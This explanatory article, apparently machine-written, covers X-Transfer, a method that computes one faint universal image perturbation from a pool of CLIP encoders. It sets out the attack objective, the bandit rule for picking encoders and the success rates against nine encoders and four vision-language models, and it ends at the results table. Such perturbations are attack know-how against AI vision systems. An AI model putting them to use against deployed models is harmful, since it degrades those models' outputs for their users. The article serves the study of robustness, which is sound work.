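# X-Transfer: universal adversarial perturbations that transfer across CLIP encoders and vision-language models

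## Background: CLIP encoders, universal perturbations and how success is measured

X-Transfer is a method for attacking computer-vision models with one reusable image pattern. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, Huang, Erfani and colleagues used up to 64 public models to compute a faint pattern. They added it to photographs and tested these on nine models they had not used to compute it. Those nine models lost, on average, about three quarters of their classification accuracy across eight datasets. The same pattern also degraded the output of four larger systems that describe images in words. Every model they attacked is a CLIP encoder or contains one.

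### CLIP and the models built on it

CLIP stands for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, a method that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, developed at OpenAI. A CLIP model has two halves. The image encoder turns an image into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a text into a vector of the same length. These vectors are embeddings, and because they share one space, a program can compare an image directly with a sentence. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between the two vectors:

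$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Radford and colleagues trained the two encoders together on 400 million images and their accompanying texts from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs (they used 32,768) and adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N false ones. For the image in pair j, with image embedding $z^x_j$ and text embedding $z^t_j$, the quantity to minimise is

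$$-\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z^x_j, z^t_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z^x_j, z^t_k)/\tau)}$$

where τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss separates near misses from true matches. A second term does the same with images and texts exchanged.

A CLIP model can classify images without labelled examples of the classes, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", embeds the sentences and the image, and picks the class whose sentence is most similar to the image. The best model of Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% this way on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. Retrieval also uses similarity, ranking images against a given caption or captions against a given image. Both tasks therefore depend on the direction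 of the image embedding, so an attacker who turns the embedding far enough from its original direction can disrupt both without choosing a class or a caption.

Vision-language models (VLMs) attach the image encoder to a language model, which answers questions about the image in text. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built LLaVA this way from CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder, a large vision transformer that cuts the image into patches 14 pixels wide. A trainable matrix converts the encoder's features into vectors like those the language model uses for words. Liu and colleagues first trained only this matrix, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then trained the matrix and the language model together on 158,000 instruction-response examples. They kept the image encoder frozen throughout.

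BLIP-2 (Li, Li et al., 2023) keeps both the image encoder and the language model frozen and trains a network, the Q-Former, to connect them. The Q-Former compresses the image features, which for ViT-L/14 are 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, into 32 vectors of 768 numbers. Li and colleagues tried CLIP's ViT-L/14 and a larger encoder from EVA-CLIP, a later variant of CLIP.

In both designs, everything the language model receives about the image has passed through the CLIP encoder, which has not been retrained since its release, so a flaw in the encoder can affect the language model too. The size of that effect is less certain. Zero-shot classification uses the encoder's final embedding, whereas LLaVA and BLIP-2 use a grid of features from at or near the last layer (BLIP-2 drops the last layer). A pattern that displaces the final embedding may not disturb those features to the same degree,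 so the damage to a VLM has to be measured directly rather than inferred from the damage to the encoder.

### Perturbations, budgets and access

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a model make a mistake. For an image x, it is an array δ of the same size, and the model receives x′ = x + δ. The perturbation is targeted if the attacker wants a particular output and non-targeted if any error will do.

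To keep the change faint, researchers set a budget. Under an L-infinity budget ε, no pixel value may change by more than ε. Huang and colleagues use ε = 12/255. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a pixel value of 100 may end up anywhere between 88 and 112, a shift of at most 4.7% of the full range. The budget doesn't limit how many values change, so the attacker may alter all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image.

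An attacker with white-box access has the architecture and parameters of the victim (the model under attack) and can calculate exactly how changing each pixel would change its output. An attacker with black-box access has neither, but can still send the victim many images and infer something from its responses, which is slow, costly and easy to notice. The alternative is a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate, a model whose parameters are available, hoping that it also works on the victim. X-Transfer is a transfer attack, and there are many possible surrogates. In their conference slides, Huang and colleagues count over 4,000 CLIP models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share trained models.

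Authors define white-box and black-box attacks differently, which matters when comparing their results. In *AdvCLIP*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use "quasi-black-box" for an attacker who has downloaded the same encoder on which the victim's owner later built a classifier. Huang and colleagues count this situation as white-box. In their own tests, they exclude all nine victim encoders, and the encoders inside the four VLMs, from the pool they use to compute the perturbation. They are less strict about data than Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), whose black-box attacker in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* also lacks a large training dataset. Huang and colleagues compute their perturbation on ImageNet and include ImageNet among their test datasets.

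### One perturbation for every image

The first adversarial perturbations were image-specific. For each new image the attacker had to solve a new optimisation problem, with the surrogate loaded and running. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that a single pattern v can do the job for most images at once. They required that v stay within the budget and that, for images drawn at random,

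$$P\big(\hat{k}(x+v) \neq \hat{k}(x)\big) \geq 1-\delta$$

where $\hat{k}(x)$ is the label the classifier gives to x and δ is here a tolerated rate of failure.

Their algorithm goes through a set of images one by one. Whenever the current pattern fails to change an image's label, the algorithm finds the smallest additional perturbation that moves the image across the classifier's decision boundary, adds it to the pattern, and trims the sum back to the budget. Several passes over 10,000 ImageNet images, with an L-infinity limit of 10 on the 0–255 scale, gave patterns that changed the label of 77.8% to 93.7% of images in a separate validation set, depending on which of six networks they attacked. A pattern computed from only 500 images fooled one network, GoogLeNet, on more than 30% of the validation set.

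That paper also found that patterns made for one network worked on others, though unevenly. The pattern from a network named VGG-19 changed at least 53% of labels on each of the other five networks, while the one from GoogLeNet changed only 39% to 46%. Perturbed images of many different classes tended to receive the same few "dominant labels". Huang and colleagues found the same with CLIP. When they added their pattern to CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 labelled 87.6% of the pictures as ships.

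Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026), in *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, note that image-specific perturbations are generally more effective than universal ones because they exploit the weaknesses of each individual image. But a universal perturbation, once computed, can be applied to any image with a single addition, which makes it well suited to large-scale attacks and to testing a model on a whole benchmark.

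Huang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of transfer. Transfer across images ("cross-data") means that the perturbation works on images other than those used to compute it, as universal perturbations are designed to do. Transfer across datasets ("cross-domain") means that it also works on a different kind of image, such as German traffic signs when it was computed on ImageNet photographs. Transfer across models means that a perturbation computed on surrogate models also works on an unseen victim model. Transfer across tasks means that a perturbation computed to displace CLIP embeddings also disrupts another task, such as captioning by a VLM. They call the combination of all four "super transferability". The tests on VLMs change the model and the task together, so they do not isolate transfer across tasks.

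### Earlier universal attacks

Huang and colleagues compare X-Transfer with six earlier methods, which fall into two generations. The older methods attack ordinary vision networks, trained to sort images into fixed classes or to mark out the objects in them. GD-UAP, by Mopuri and colleagues, needs no images in its basic form. It starts from a random pattern, feeds only that pattern to the network, and adjusts it to maximise the product of the activation magnitudes at many layers. The idea is that a pattern that strongly activates the network's feature detectors will obscure the content of any image it is added to. TRM-UAP, which Liu, Feng and colleagues published in 2023, is also data-free. Meta-UAP, by Weng and colleagues (2024), uses several classifiers at once.

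Attacks on CLIP itself began with AdvCLIP. Zhou and colleagues trained a generator network to produce a universal pattern that separates an image's embedding from those of its caption and disrupts which images' embeddings lie near each other. They designed it mainly for a visible patch covering a small part of the image, and for an attacker who has the encoder the victim model was built on, so a black-box test is harder than the setting it was designed for. Zhang, Huang and Bai followed with ETU, in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Pre-trained Models* (2024). ETU is a black-box attack that relies on a data augmentation named ScMix, which mixes images with themselves and with one another to make the training data more varied. *One Perturbation is Enough* (2024), by Fang, Kong and colleagues, introduced C-PGC, which trains generators for both an image perturbation and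 a universal change to the text, whereas X-Transfer alters only the image.

Huang and colleagues list the models behind each pattern in their comparison:

| Method | Surrogate | Images used with CLIP surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| GD-UAP | a ResNet-152 classifier, or a segmentation model built on ResNet-152 | – |
| TRM-UAP | a GoogLeNet or a ResNet-152 classifier | – |
| Meta-UAP | DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 classifiers together | – |
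| AdvCLIP | OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 or CLIP ResNet-101 | NUS-WIDE |
| ETU | OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 or a CLIP ResNet | Flickr30K |
| C-PGC | OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 or CLIP ResNet-101 | Flickr30K or MSCOCO |

The paper gives the ResNet used for ETU as ResNet-50 in one place and ResNet-101 in another. The three CLIP attacks generate each perturbation from a single encoder, whereas X-Transfer draws on a pool of encoders.

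According to Huang and colleagues, the ETU and C-PGC papers showed transfer across images, models and tasks but did not study transfer across datasets. The ETU abstract reports experiments on several datasets, but these may not have tested a pattern on a dataset other than the one used to compute it. The claim by Huang and colleagues to be first with all four kinds of transfer therefore depends partly on how one reads the earlier work.

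### What the attack success rate measures

Huang and colleagues report non-targeted results as an attack success rate (ASR), which they define as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{adv}}}{s_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the model's score on the original images, and $s_{\text{adv}}$ is its score after the attacker adds the perturbation to all of them. The score is the task's usual metric, which is accuracy for classification, the share of queries with a correct first result for retrieval, and CIDEr for captioning. CIDEr measures how closely a caption agrees with captions that people wrote for the same image.

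Suppose an encoder correctly classifies 90% of the images in a ten-class dataset, but only 10% under attack. The attack success rate (ASR) is (90 − 10)/90, or 88.9%. If the classes are of equal size, the encoder would also score 10% by guessing at random or by giving every image the same label. An attack can therefore reduce accuracy to chance and still have an ASR well below 100%.

An attack that reduces a classifier with clean accuracy a to chance on C equal classes has an ASR of (a − 1/C)/a. This is 98.6% with 100 classes and a clean accuracy of 70%, but only 80% with ten classes and a clean accuracy of 50%. An attack could exceed these values by steering each image to a wrong class, which would push accuracy below chance. A fixed pattern that drives most images towards the same label is unlikely to do this on a balanced dataset, so the values are practical upper limits. A classifier with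 an ASR of 88% on ten classes may therefore have failed as completely as one with an ASR of 98% on 100 classes, and an average over datasets mixes figures with different upper limits.

The ASR in the X-Transfer paper differs from the share of images fooled, which other papers report under similar names. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report a "fooling ratio", the proportion of images whose label changes. Zhang and colleagues use "attack success rate" for the percentage of adversarial examples that deceive the model. These measures can give very different values. If accuracy falls from 60% to 30%, the ASR in the X-Transfer paper is 50%, but the share of images with a changed label could be anything from 30% to 100%, because images that were already misclassified may also change to another wrong label or to the right one.

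The maximum ASR is harder to determine for VLMs. A language model can answer some questions correctly from their wording alone, and a caption of the wrong scene still shares common phrases with the right one. The minimum score under attack is therefore above zero, and it can't be calculated from the number of classes. The ASR can also be negative. AdvCLIP's perturbation has an ASR of −0.9% for one VLM's captions, which means that the captions scored slightly better with the perturbation than without it.

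## How X-Transfer makes one perturbation from many encoders

### The objective

In the non-targeted version of X-Transfer, the attacker looks for a pattern δ that turns each image's embedding as far as possible from its original direction. For a surrogate image encoder $f_I$ and images x drawn from a collection D, the problem is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(f_I(x+\delta),\, f_I(x)\big)$$

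The attacker needs no labels, captions or text encoder for this. In the targeted version, the attacker chooses a sentence t, embeds it with the surrogate's text encoder $f_T$, and pulls every image towards it:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(f_I(x+\delta),\, f_T(t)\big)$$

Earlier attacks on CLIP had already worked directly on embeddings in this way. Huang and colleagues add a way of using many surrogates. If $\mathcal{L}(f_i,\delta,x)$ is the similarity that encoder i gives for image x, the non-targeted attacker minimises the average over k encoders:

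$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathcal{L}(f_i,\delta,x)$$

This formula averages the losses rather than the embeddings, so the attacker can mix encoders with different architectures, embedding sizes and training losses. Each cosine similarity is a single number, and its gradient with respect to δ has the shape of the image, whichever encoder is used. Embeddings from different encoders may have different lengths, such as 512 and 768 numbers, which makes averaging them impossible. Even embeddings of equal length have unrelated coordinates if their encoders were trained separately.

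### One step of the algorithm

The attacker starts with a random δ and keeps two numbers for each encoder in the pool: a running average of its loss, $R_i$, and a count of how often the algorithm has picked it, $n_i$. Both start at zero. Each step then goes as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 images at random from ImageNet and add δ to each of them.
2. Compute a score for every encoder from its $R_i$ and $n_i$, and pick the k encoders with the highest scores.
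3. Run the original and the perturbed images through those k encoders, compute each encoder's loss, and update its $R_i$ and $n_i$.
4. Average the k losses and calculate the gradient with respect to δ, which shows how a small change to each value of the pattern would change the average.
5. Move every value of δ by 0.5/255 in the direction that lowers the loss.
6. Set any value that has passed 12/255 or −12/255 back to that limit.

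Step 5 uses only the sign of the gradient, so every value in δ moves by the same amount regardless of the size of its gradient. A value needs 48 steps in the same direction to cross the whole budget. Huang and colleagues make one pass over ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, in about 1,250 steps. Since all 1,024 images in a batch share the same δ, changes that help with only a few of them tend to cancel out in the gradient.

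Step 2 saves computation because the algorithm ranks the whole pool using stored numbers, without running any encoder. But δ keeps changing, so an encoder's $R_i$ goes out of date while the algorithm leaves that encoder unpicked.

### How the algorithm picks encoders

The choice of encoders resembles a problem known as the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler wants to play the machine that has paid best so far, but also has to try the others in case one of them is better. Huang and colleagues use a standard solution, the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which gives encoder i the score

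$$\mathrm{UCB}_i = R_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

where n is the total number of picks so far. In the non-targeted attack, the "payout" is the loss itself. A high loss means that the perturbed images still have nearly their original embeddings, so a high $R_i$ marks an encoder that the pattern has not yet fooled. The second term is a bonus for encoders with few picks.

Huang and colleagues call R a cumulative reward, but in their algorithm it is a moving average, $R_i \leftarrow (1-m)R_i + m\mathcal{L}_i$, where m sets how fast old losses fade. A reimplementation that summed the losses instead would keep picking the same encoders even after fooling them, because the losses are positive and each pick would raise an encoder's total.

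Take an invented pool of three encoders after 100 picks, with k = 1:

| Encoder | R | Picks | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 40 | 0.48 | 1.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 10 | 0.96 | 1.26 |
| C | 0.5 | 50 | 0.43 | 0.93 |

The algorithm picks A, the encoder that has resisted best. Suppose the update makes some progress against A and lowers A's R to 0.75. A now has 41 picks and a score of 1.22, while B still has 1.26, so the algorithm picks B next. B's R is low because the pattern fooled it when last checked, but the algorithm has checked it only ten times, so its bonus is still large. C has a higher R than B but a lower score, because 50 picks have removed most of its bonus.

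Over a full run, the bonus spreads the picks fairly widely across the encoders. With 16 encoders and four picks per step, n reaches about 5,000. An encoder with an average number of picks (about 313) then has a bonus of 0.23, and one with half as many has a bonus of 0.33. An encoder whose R is 0.1 below the average should therefore get about half the average number of picks, and no encoder is permanently excluded.

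R is also an imperfect measure of resistance. If two unrelated photographs typically have a similarity of 0.5 in one encoder and 0.2 in another, the first encoder will keep a higher R even when the pattern has completely scrambled both encoders' outputs. The algorithm will then pick the first encoder even though there is little left to gain from it.

The targeted attack needs the opposite sign. A high similarity to the chosen text means success, so an encoder with a high similarity should get fewer picks. Huang and colleagues state this, but they also write that they use the loss value as the reward in both cases. If that value is the similarity from the targeted objective, the rule gives more picks to the encoders that the pattern has already fooled. Using the negative similarity as the loss fixes this and lets the attacker keep the minimising update in step 5.

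In the largest pool, the ten encoders picked most often were mostly vision transformers (ViTs), including large ViT-H/14 models trained on the web-scale datasets MetaCLIP and DFN5B. ViT-L/14 was the architecture picked most often, probably because the pool contains so many of them, but only two ViT-L/14 encoders were in the top ten. Huang and colleagues conclude that ViTs are harder to fool. They also found that patterns computed on ResNets, an older convolutional design, transfer poorly to ViTs, but patterns computed on ViTs transfer to convolutional encoders. Architecture may not be the whole explanation, because every ResNet in their pools was trained on CC12M or YFCC15M, which are much smaller than the datasets used for most of the ViTs.

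### The three pools and their cost

Huang and colleagues built three pools, which they call search spaces, from OpenCLIP, an open-source library of CLIP models. In the table, ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H are vision transformers of increasing size, and ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional design.

| | Base | Mid | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoders in the pool (N) | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Encoders picked per step (k) | 4 | 8 | 16 |
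| ResNet | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| ConvNeXt | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| ViT-B | 4 | 12 | 17 |
| ViT-L or similar size | 4 | 11 | 13 |
| ViT-H or larger | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Other variants | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Average zero-shot ASR | 69.2% | 73.6% | 75.6% |

The last row averages the ASR over the nine victim encoders and eight datasets. The "other variants" include small encoders for mobile phones and models with multilingual text encoders.

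Some of the 64 models are closely related, which makes the set less varied. The Large pool has three pairs in which each pair is one model saved after 31 and 32 rounds of training. Three of its ConvNeXt models are versions of the same design trained on the same dataset.

Huang and colleagues estimate that X-Transfer needs about k/N of the computation required to run all N encoders at every step, which is a quarter for each of the three pools. They note that communication between processors, loading model weights and a few slow encoders can change the actual figure. The estimate also assumes that all encoders need the same amount of computation, so the reduction is probably smaller where the rule selects large encoders more often, as in the Large pool.

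X-Transfer uses about a quarter of the compute needed to run every encoder in the pool, but that amount still grows with the pool. The attacker runs four encoders per step with the Base pool and 16 with the Large pool, whose encoders are also bigger on average. Running fewer encoders per step may work nearly as well. In the Base pool, Huang and colleagues found that picking one encoder per step gave results comparable to the best from that pool, and that the attack success rate did not rise as they picked more.

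### What produces the gain

With one encoder and no pool, the same objective gives an average zero-shot ASR of 48.4%, which is close to the best earlier methods. The 16-encoder pool raises it to 69.2%. Huang and colleagues ran several variants that help to explain the difference:

| Encoders | How the algorithm picks them | Loss | Images | Average zero-shot ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | X-Transfer | ImageNet | 48.4% |
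| 16 | at random | X-Transfer | ImageNet | 66.9% |
| 16 | epsilon-greedy | X-Transfer | ImageNet | 69.0% |
| 16 | UCB | X-Transfer | ImageNet | 69.2% |
| 16 | UCB | X-Transfer | MSCOCO | 65.4% |
| 16 | UCB | ETU | ImageNet | 48.2% |

The paper doesn't name the pool used to compare picking rules, but the UCB result matches the one reported for the Base pool. Epsilon-greedy is a simpler rule that picks encoders at random part of the time (here half) and otherwise picks those with the highest R.

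Having 16 encoders to pick from at random accounts for 18.5 of the 20.8 points gained, or 89%. Using the reward to choose encoders adds another 2.1 points with epsilon-greedy or 2.3 with UCB. Yet Huang and colleagues conclude that "the reward metric is the primary driver behind X-Transfer's success". Their figures support a narrower claim, that using the reward matters more than which of the two reward-based rules the attacker chooses. They report one figure per rule, with no spread over repeated runs, so even the 2.3 points could be partly due to chance.

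Random picking works so well because it gives every encoder equal weight over many steps. On average, the attacker therefore follows the same gradient as with all 16 encoders at once, but with more noise. Training a neural network on small random batches of data relies on the same principle.

X-Transfer also describes using all 16 encoders at every step as the optimum for the Base pool, which supports the same conclusion. There is nothing to select when every encoder is used, so the reward does not contribute to the pattern. The reward is useful in practice because it recovers most of what the attacker loses by running only a few encoders per step, with a fraction of the compute.

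The choice of loss matters as well as the pool. ETU, an earlier attack on CLIP, has a more specialised loss. Its original pattern, computed on one encoder, reached 49.8%. When Huang and colleagues combined its loss with the Base pool and their picking rule, it reached 48.2%, so the 15 extra encoders brought no benefit. ETU's original score may have been raised by its single surrogate, OpenAI's ViT-B/16, which is also one of the nine victims, but the 21-point gap between ETU's loss and X-Transfer's on the same pool is too large for that to explain. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to the generic form of their own objective, but they do not test which part of the ETU loss fails to scale.

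The choice of images has a smaller effect than the encoder pool. Replacing ImageNet with MSCOCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes, lowers the average by 3.8 points. Huang and colleagues call this similar performance and conclude that super transferability does not depend on the surrogate dataset. That is fair compared with the 20.8 points from the pool, but the loss is larger than the gain from the reward they call the main driver. MSCOCO is also much smaller than ImageNet, so if they again made only one pass, the pattern received far fewer updates. On ImageNet's test images, the ASR fell by only 2.9 points, from 56.0% to 53.1%, so computing the pattern on ImageNet gave it little special advantage there.

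The look of the patterns also depends more on the encoders than on the images used to compute them. Patterns from the three main pools resemble buildings mixed with fragments of nonsensical text. When Huang and colleagues instead used four CLIP encoders that others had fine-tuned on aerial and satellite images, the patterns looked like such images, whether computed on ImageNet or on the satellite dataset. The building shapes may therefore come from the usual encoders' training data, although the evidence is visual and the contents of most of those datasets are poorly documented.

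### Does a larger pool keep helping?

The average ASR rises from 69.2% with 16 encoders to 73.6% with 32 and 75.6% with 64. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, studied the same question for image-specific attacks. They used up to 64 ordinary image classifiers as surrogates, with a budget of 8/255, and tried to make seven other classifiers see a chosen object, such as a ship or a deer. For ensembles of T randomly chosen surrogates, with T doubling from 1 to 64, they found that the success rate approximately followed

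$$\mathrm{ASR} = \alpha \log T + C$$

Here ASR is the share of perturbed images that the victim assigns to the chosen class. The slope α depends on the victim's architecture, and C depends on factors such as the target class and the attack settings. Under this law, each doubling of the ensemble raises ASR by the same number of points. When T was small, the results varied widely depending on which surrogates were in the ensemble.

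X-Transfer motivates the law with a theorem. Let x* be the perturbed image that minimises the expected loss over all possible models, and let x̂ be the one that minimises the average loss over T surrogates. Suppose the surrogates are independent draws from the same distribution of models, and x̂ approaches x* as T grows. Then the distance between x̂ and x* shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, and the excess loss shrinks in proportion to 1/T. Four times as many surrogates would halve the distance and cut the excess loss to a quarter.

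The logarithmic law is a fit to measurements of a different quantity and doesn't follow from the theorem. Liu and colleagues note that their models, all public and all trained on ImageNet, are not strictly independent draws, and they treat the theorem only as a sign that the attack should converge. The independence assumption fits the X-Transfer pools even less well, because Huang and colleagues chose the encoders by hand and included several near-duplicates.

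X-Transfer's ASR grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of encoders. Going from one encoder to 16 adds an average of 5.2 points per doubling, going from 16 to 32 adds 4.4, and going from 32 to 64 adds only 2.0. Part of the slowdown could come from datasets where the attack already removes almost all accuracy. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the German traffic signs (GTSRB), the ASR hardly changes between the three pools. But on the other five datasets, the average ASR rises from 56.1% to 63.2% to 66.0%, so the second doubling still adds less than half as much as the first. Three pools are too few to tell whether the gains are approaching zero.

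They are also hard to interpret because other things change along with pool size. As the pool grows, k rises from 4 to 16, though the results within the Base pool suggest that this matters little. The added encoders are often larger, and some are closely related to the victims. The Mid pool adds a SigLIP encoder trained on the WebLI dataset, like one of the nine victims. The Large pool adds seven encoders trained on MetaCLIP data, as another victim was, and a variant of a third victim, the EVA02-E encoder. A pattern may transfer better from the Large pool because of these relatives rather than because the pool has 64 encoders. To isolate the effect of pool size, an attacker could draw random pools of different sizes from the same 64 encoders, hold k fixed and repeat each draw several times, much as Liu and colleagues did with their classifiers.

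Their other experiments do make it more plausible that using more surrogates helps. Success rose with T against several defended classifiers, including adversarially trained ones. With a group of CLIP encoders as surrogates, more than 90% of their attempts succeeded against GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, two commercial models of the time. But their perturbations were image-specific, so the slope of their law and their success rates don't carry over directly to X-Transfer.

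## How far the perturbation transfers to other encoders and to vision-language models

Huang and colleagues tested their perturbations on nine CLIP encoders. Five are OpenAI's original models (ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14). The other four, SigLIP, EVA-CLIP, CLIPA and MetaCLIP, belong to later families that changed CLIP's training method or data. The test images came from eight classification datasets and from MSCOCO, which they used for retrieval.

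### Results on the nine encoders

The table compares the attack success rate (ASR) of the 64-encoder pattern, averaged over the nine victims, with that of the best earlier method on each test.

| Test | X-Transfer | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures, 100 classes) | 97.8% | 93.4% (Meta-UAP) |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 89.4% | 73.5% (Meta-UAP) |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 classes) | 87.6% | 79.3% (Meta-UAP) |
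| Food101 (dishes) | 80.1% | 51.3% (C-PGC) |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 65.0% | 37.9% (C-PGC) |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 64.6% | 39.2% (C-PGC) |
| ImageNet | 63.4% | 40.4% (C-PGC) |
| STL10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 57.1% | 28.2% (C-PGC) |
| Average of the eight | 75.6% | 51.6% (C-PGC) |
| MSCOCO, finding the caption | 71.8% | 43.8% (C-PGC) |
| MSCOCO, finding the image | 65.8% | 35.7% (C-PGC) |

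X-Transfer has the highest rate in every row. At these rates, an encoder that normally classifies 70% of ImageNet images correctly would classify about 26% correctly under X-Transfer and 42% under C-PGC.

X-Transfer's lead is smallest on the two CIFAR datasets, where little accuracy is left to remove. On CIFAR-10, an ASR of 87.6% is close to the practical ceiling for ten classes. The ASR is 30 points lower on STL10, which has nearly the same ten classes. Resolution probably explains much of the difference. CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide, so they blur when enlarged to 224 and have little detail to interfere with a perturbation computed at full size. Even Meta-UAP, which uses no CLIP model, removes 93.4% of the accuracy on CIFAR-100. ImageNet, SUN397, Stanford Cars and STL10 are therefore better tests of what X-Transfer adds. On these four, its average ASR is 62.5%, compared with 36.4% for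 C-PGC's best results.

The labels that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 gives to perturbed images fit this explanation. The encoder labels 99.2% of CIFAR-100 images "ray", but its most common label on ImageNet, "jay", accounts for only 18.0%. How the pattern looks to people is a poor guide to the errors it causes. It resembles buildings, but many of the encoder's labels involve cheese, including "cheese factory" for 30.7% of SUN397 images. The three most common labels on Food101 are cheese plate, grilled cheese sandwich and cheesecake.

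X-Transfer's lead over earlier methods comes partly from its larger pool of surrogate encoders and partly from the method itself. With a single surrogate, it scores slightly lower on average than C-PGC and Meta-UAP. Huang and colleagues tested ETU with a larger pool, but not C-PGC or Meta-UAP. They also used only C-PGC's image perturbation and left out its change to the text. However, C-PGC had an advantage because its surrogate, OpenAI's ViT-B/16, is also one of the nine victims.

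Huang and colleagues also made patterns without the 12/255 limit. One version penalises the total size of the change (its L2 norm) rather than capping the change to each pixel, and another covers part of the image with a patch. With 64 encoders, the L2 version reaches an average ASR of 89.7% and the patch reaches 96.0%. They present the rise in ASR with pool size as further evidence of scaling, but they also weakened the penalty on perturbation size as the pool grew. Between 32 and 64 encoders, the patch's ASR rises from 55.9% to 96.0% while the penalty's weight halves, so some of the gain may come from a larger patch rather than from more encoders.

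### How independent the victims are of the pool

The tests are black-box in the sense that no victim's parameters are in the pool. Four of the nine victims nevertheless have close relatives there:

| Victim | Closest relatives in the 64-encoder pool |
|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | a larger SigLIP encoder trained on the same dataset |
| EVA02-E/14 | EVA02-E/14-plus, trained on the same dataset with about nine billion samples instead of four |
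| CLIPA ViT-H/14 | a smaller and a larger CLIPA encoder trained on the same dataset |
| MetaCLIP ViT-bigG/14 | seven smaller MetaCLIP encoders, four of them trained on the same dataset |
| OpenAI's five encoders | none trained on OpenAI's dataset, though many share an architecture |

Such relatives are likely to help. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tests transfer between versions of LLaVA with different image encoders, all hardened against attack. Perturbations transferred well between CLIP-based versions, and between two versions with encoders from another family, AdvXL. They transferred much less between the two families, even with the same language model. These families are further apart than SigLIP and MetaCLIP, so the test doesn't show how much a relative within the CLIP family adds.

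The five OpenAI encoders are a cleaner test. Huang and colleagues give results for individual encoders only as charts, and state that X-Transfer leads on all nine. But the averages set a lower limit for the OpenAI encoders. Even if ASR were 100% on the four related encoders, the OpenAI encoders would have to average 56.1% to bring the overall average to 75.6%. By the same calculation, the minimum is 34.1% on ImageNet and 49.2% for finding captions. The true values are probably higher, since the attack is unlikely to have succeeded completely on all four related encoders. Transfer to the OpenAI encoders is therefore substantial, although the ImageNet minimum doesn't establish a lead over earlier attacks on that dataset.

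There is also direct evidence that the perturbation transfers to OpenAI's ViT-L/14. If the encoder labels 99.2% of CIFAR-100 pictures as rays, and only 1% of them are rays, its accuracy is at most 1.8%. It fails almost completely even though the pool contains no related encoder, but CIFAR-100 is one of the easiest datasets to attack.

Results for individual encoders matter because transfer can be very uneven, and an average would hide the differences. Zhang and colleagues tested ETU's pattern, computed on OpenAI's ViT-B/16, on OpenAI's other encoders. When the model had to find the caption for an image, the pattern succeeded in 56.8% of cases on ResNet-50 but 20.9% on ViT-L/14.

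Many encoders related to the target are public, so a real attacker can use them too. Including them in the pool fairly simulates an attack on a model built from a well-known family. The results are weaker evidence about a private encoder whose architecture, data and training method differ from everything in the pool.

### Captions and answers from four vision-language models

All four vision-language models (VLMs) date from 2023 and use language models with roughly one to seven billion parameters. BLIP-2 and LLaVA appeared in the background section. OpenFlamingo is an open reproduction of DeepMind's Flamingo, and MiniGPT-4 is a chat model that can answer questions about images. The tests cover captioning photographs from MSCOCO and Flickr30K and answering questions from OK-VQA and VizWiz. The OK-VQA questions require outside knowledge, and the VizWiz questions come from blind people asking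 about photographs they took.

The table gives the ASR of the 64-encoder pattern, with the best earlier method in brackets.

| VLM | Image encoder | MSCOCO | Flickr30K | OK-VQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 64.1% (13.0%) | 52.8% (12.6%) | 53.7% (17.2%) | 67.3% (42.8%) |
| OpenFlamingo | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 53.3% (22.9%) | 46.8% (22.1%) | 28.3% (13.4%) | 41.7% (31.4%) |
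| LLaVA | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 29.6% (17.2%) | 24.7% (15.6%) | 31.5% (11.7%) | 40.3% (28.8%) |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 28.6% (12.1%) | 25.7% (14.6%) | 17.6% (6.3%) | 4.0% (8.7%) |

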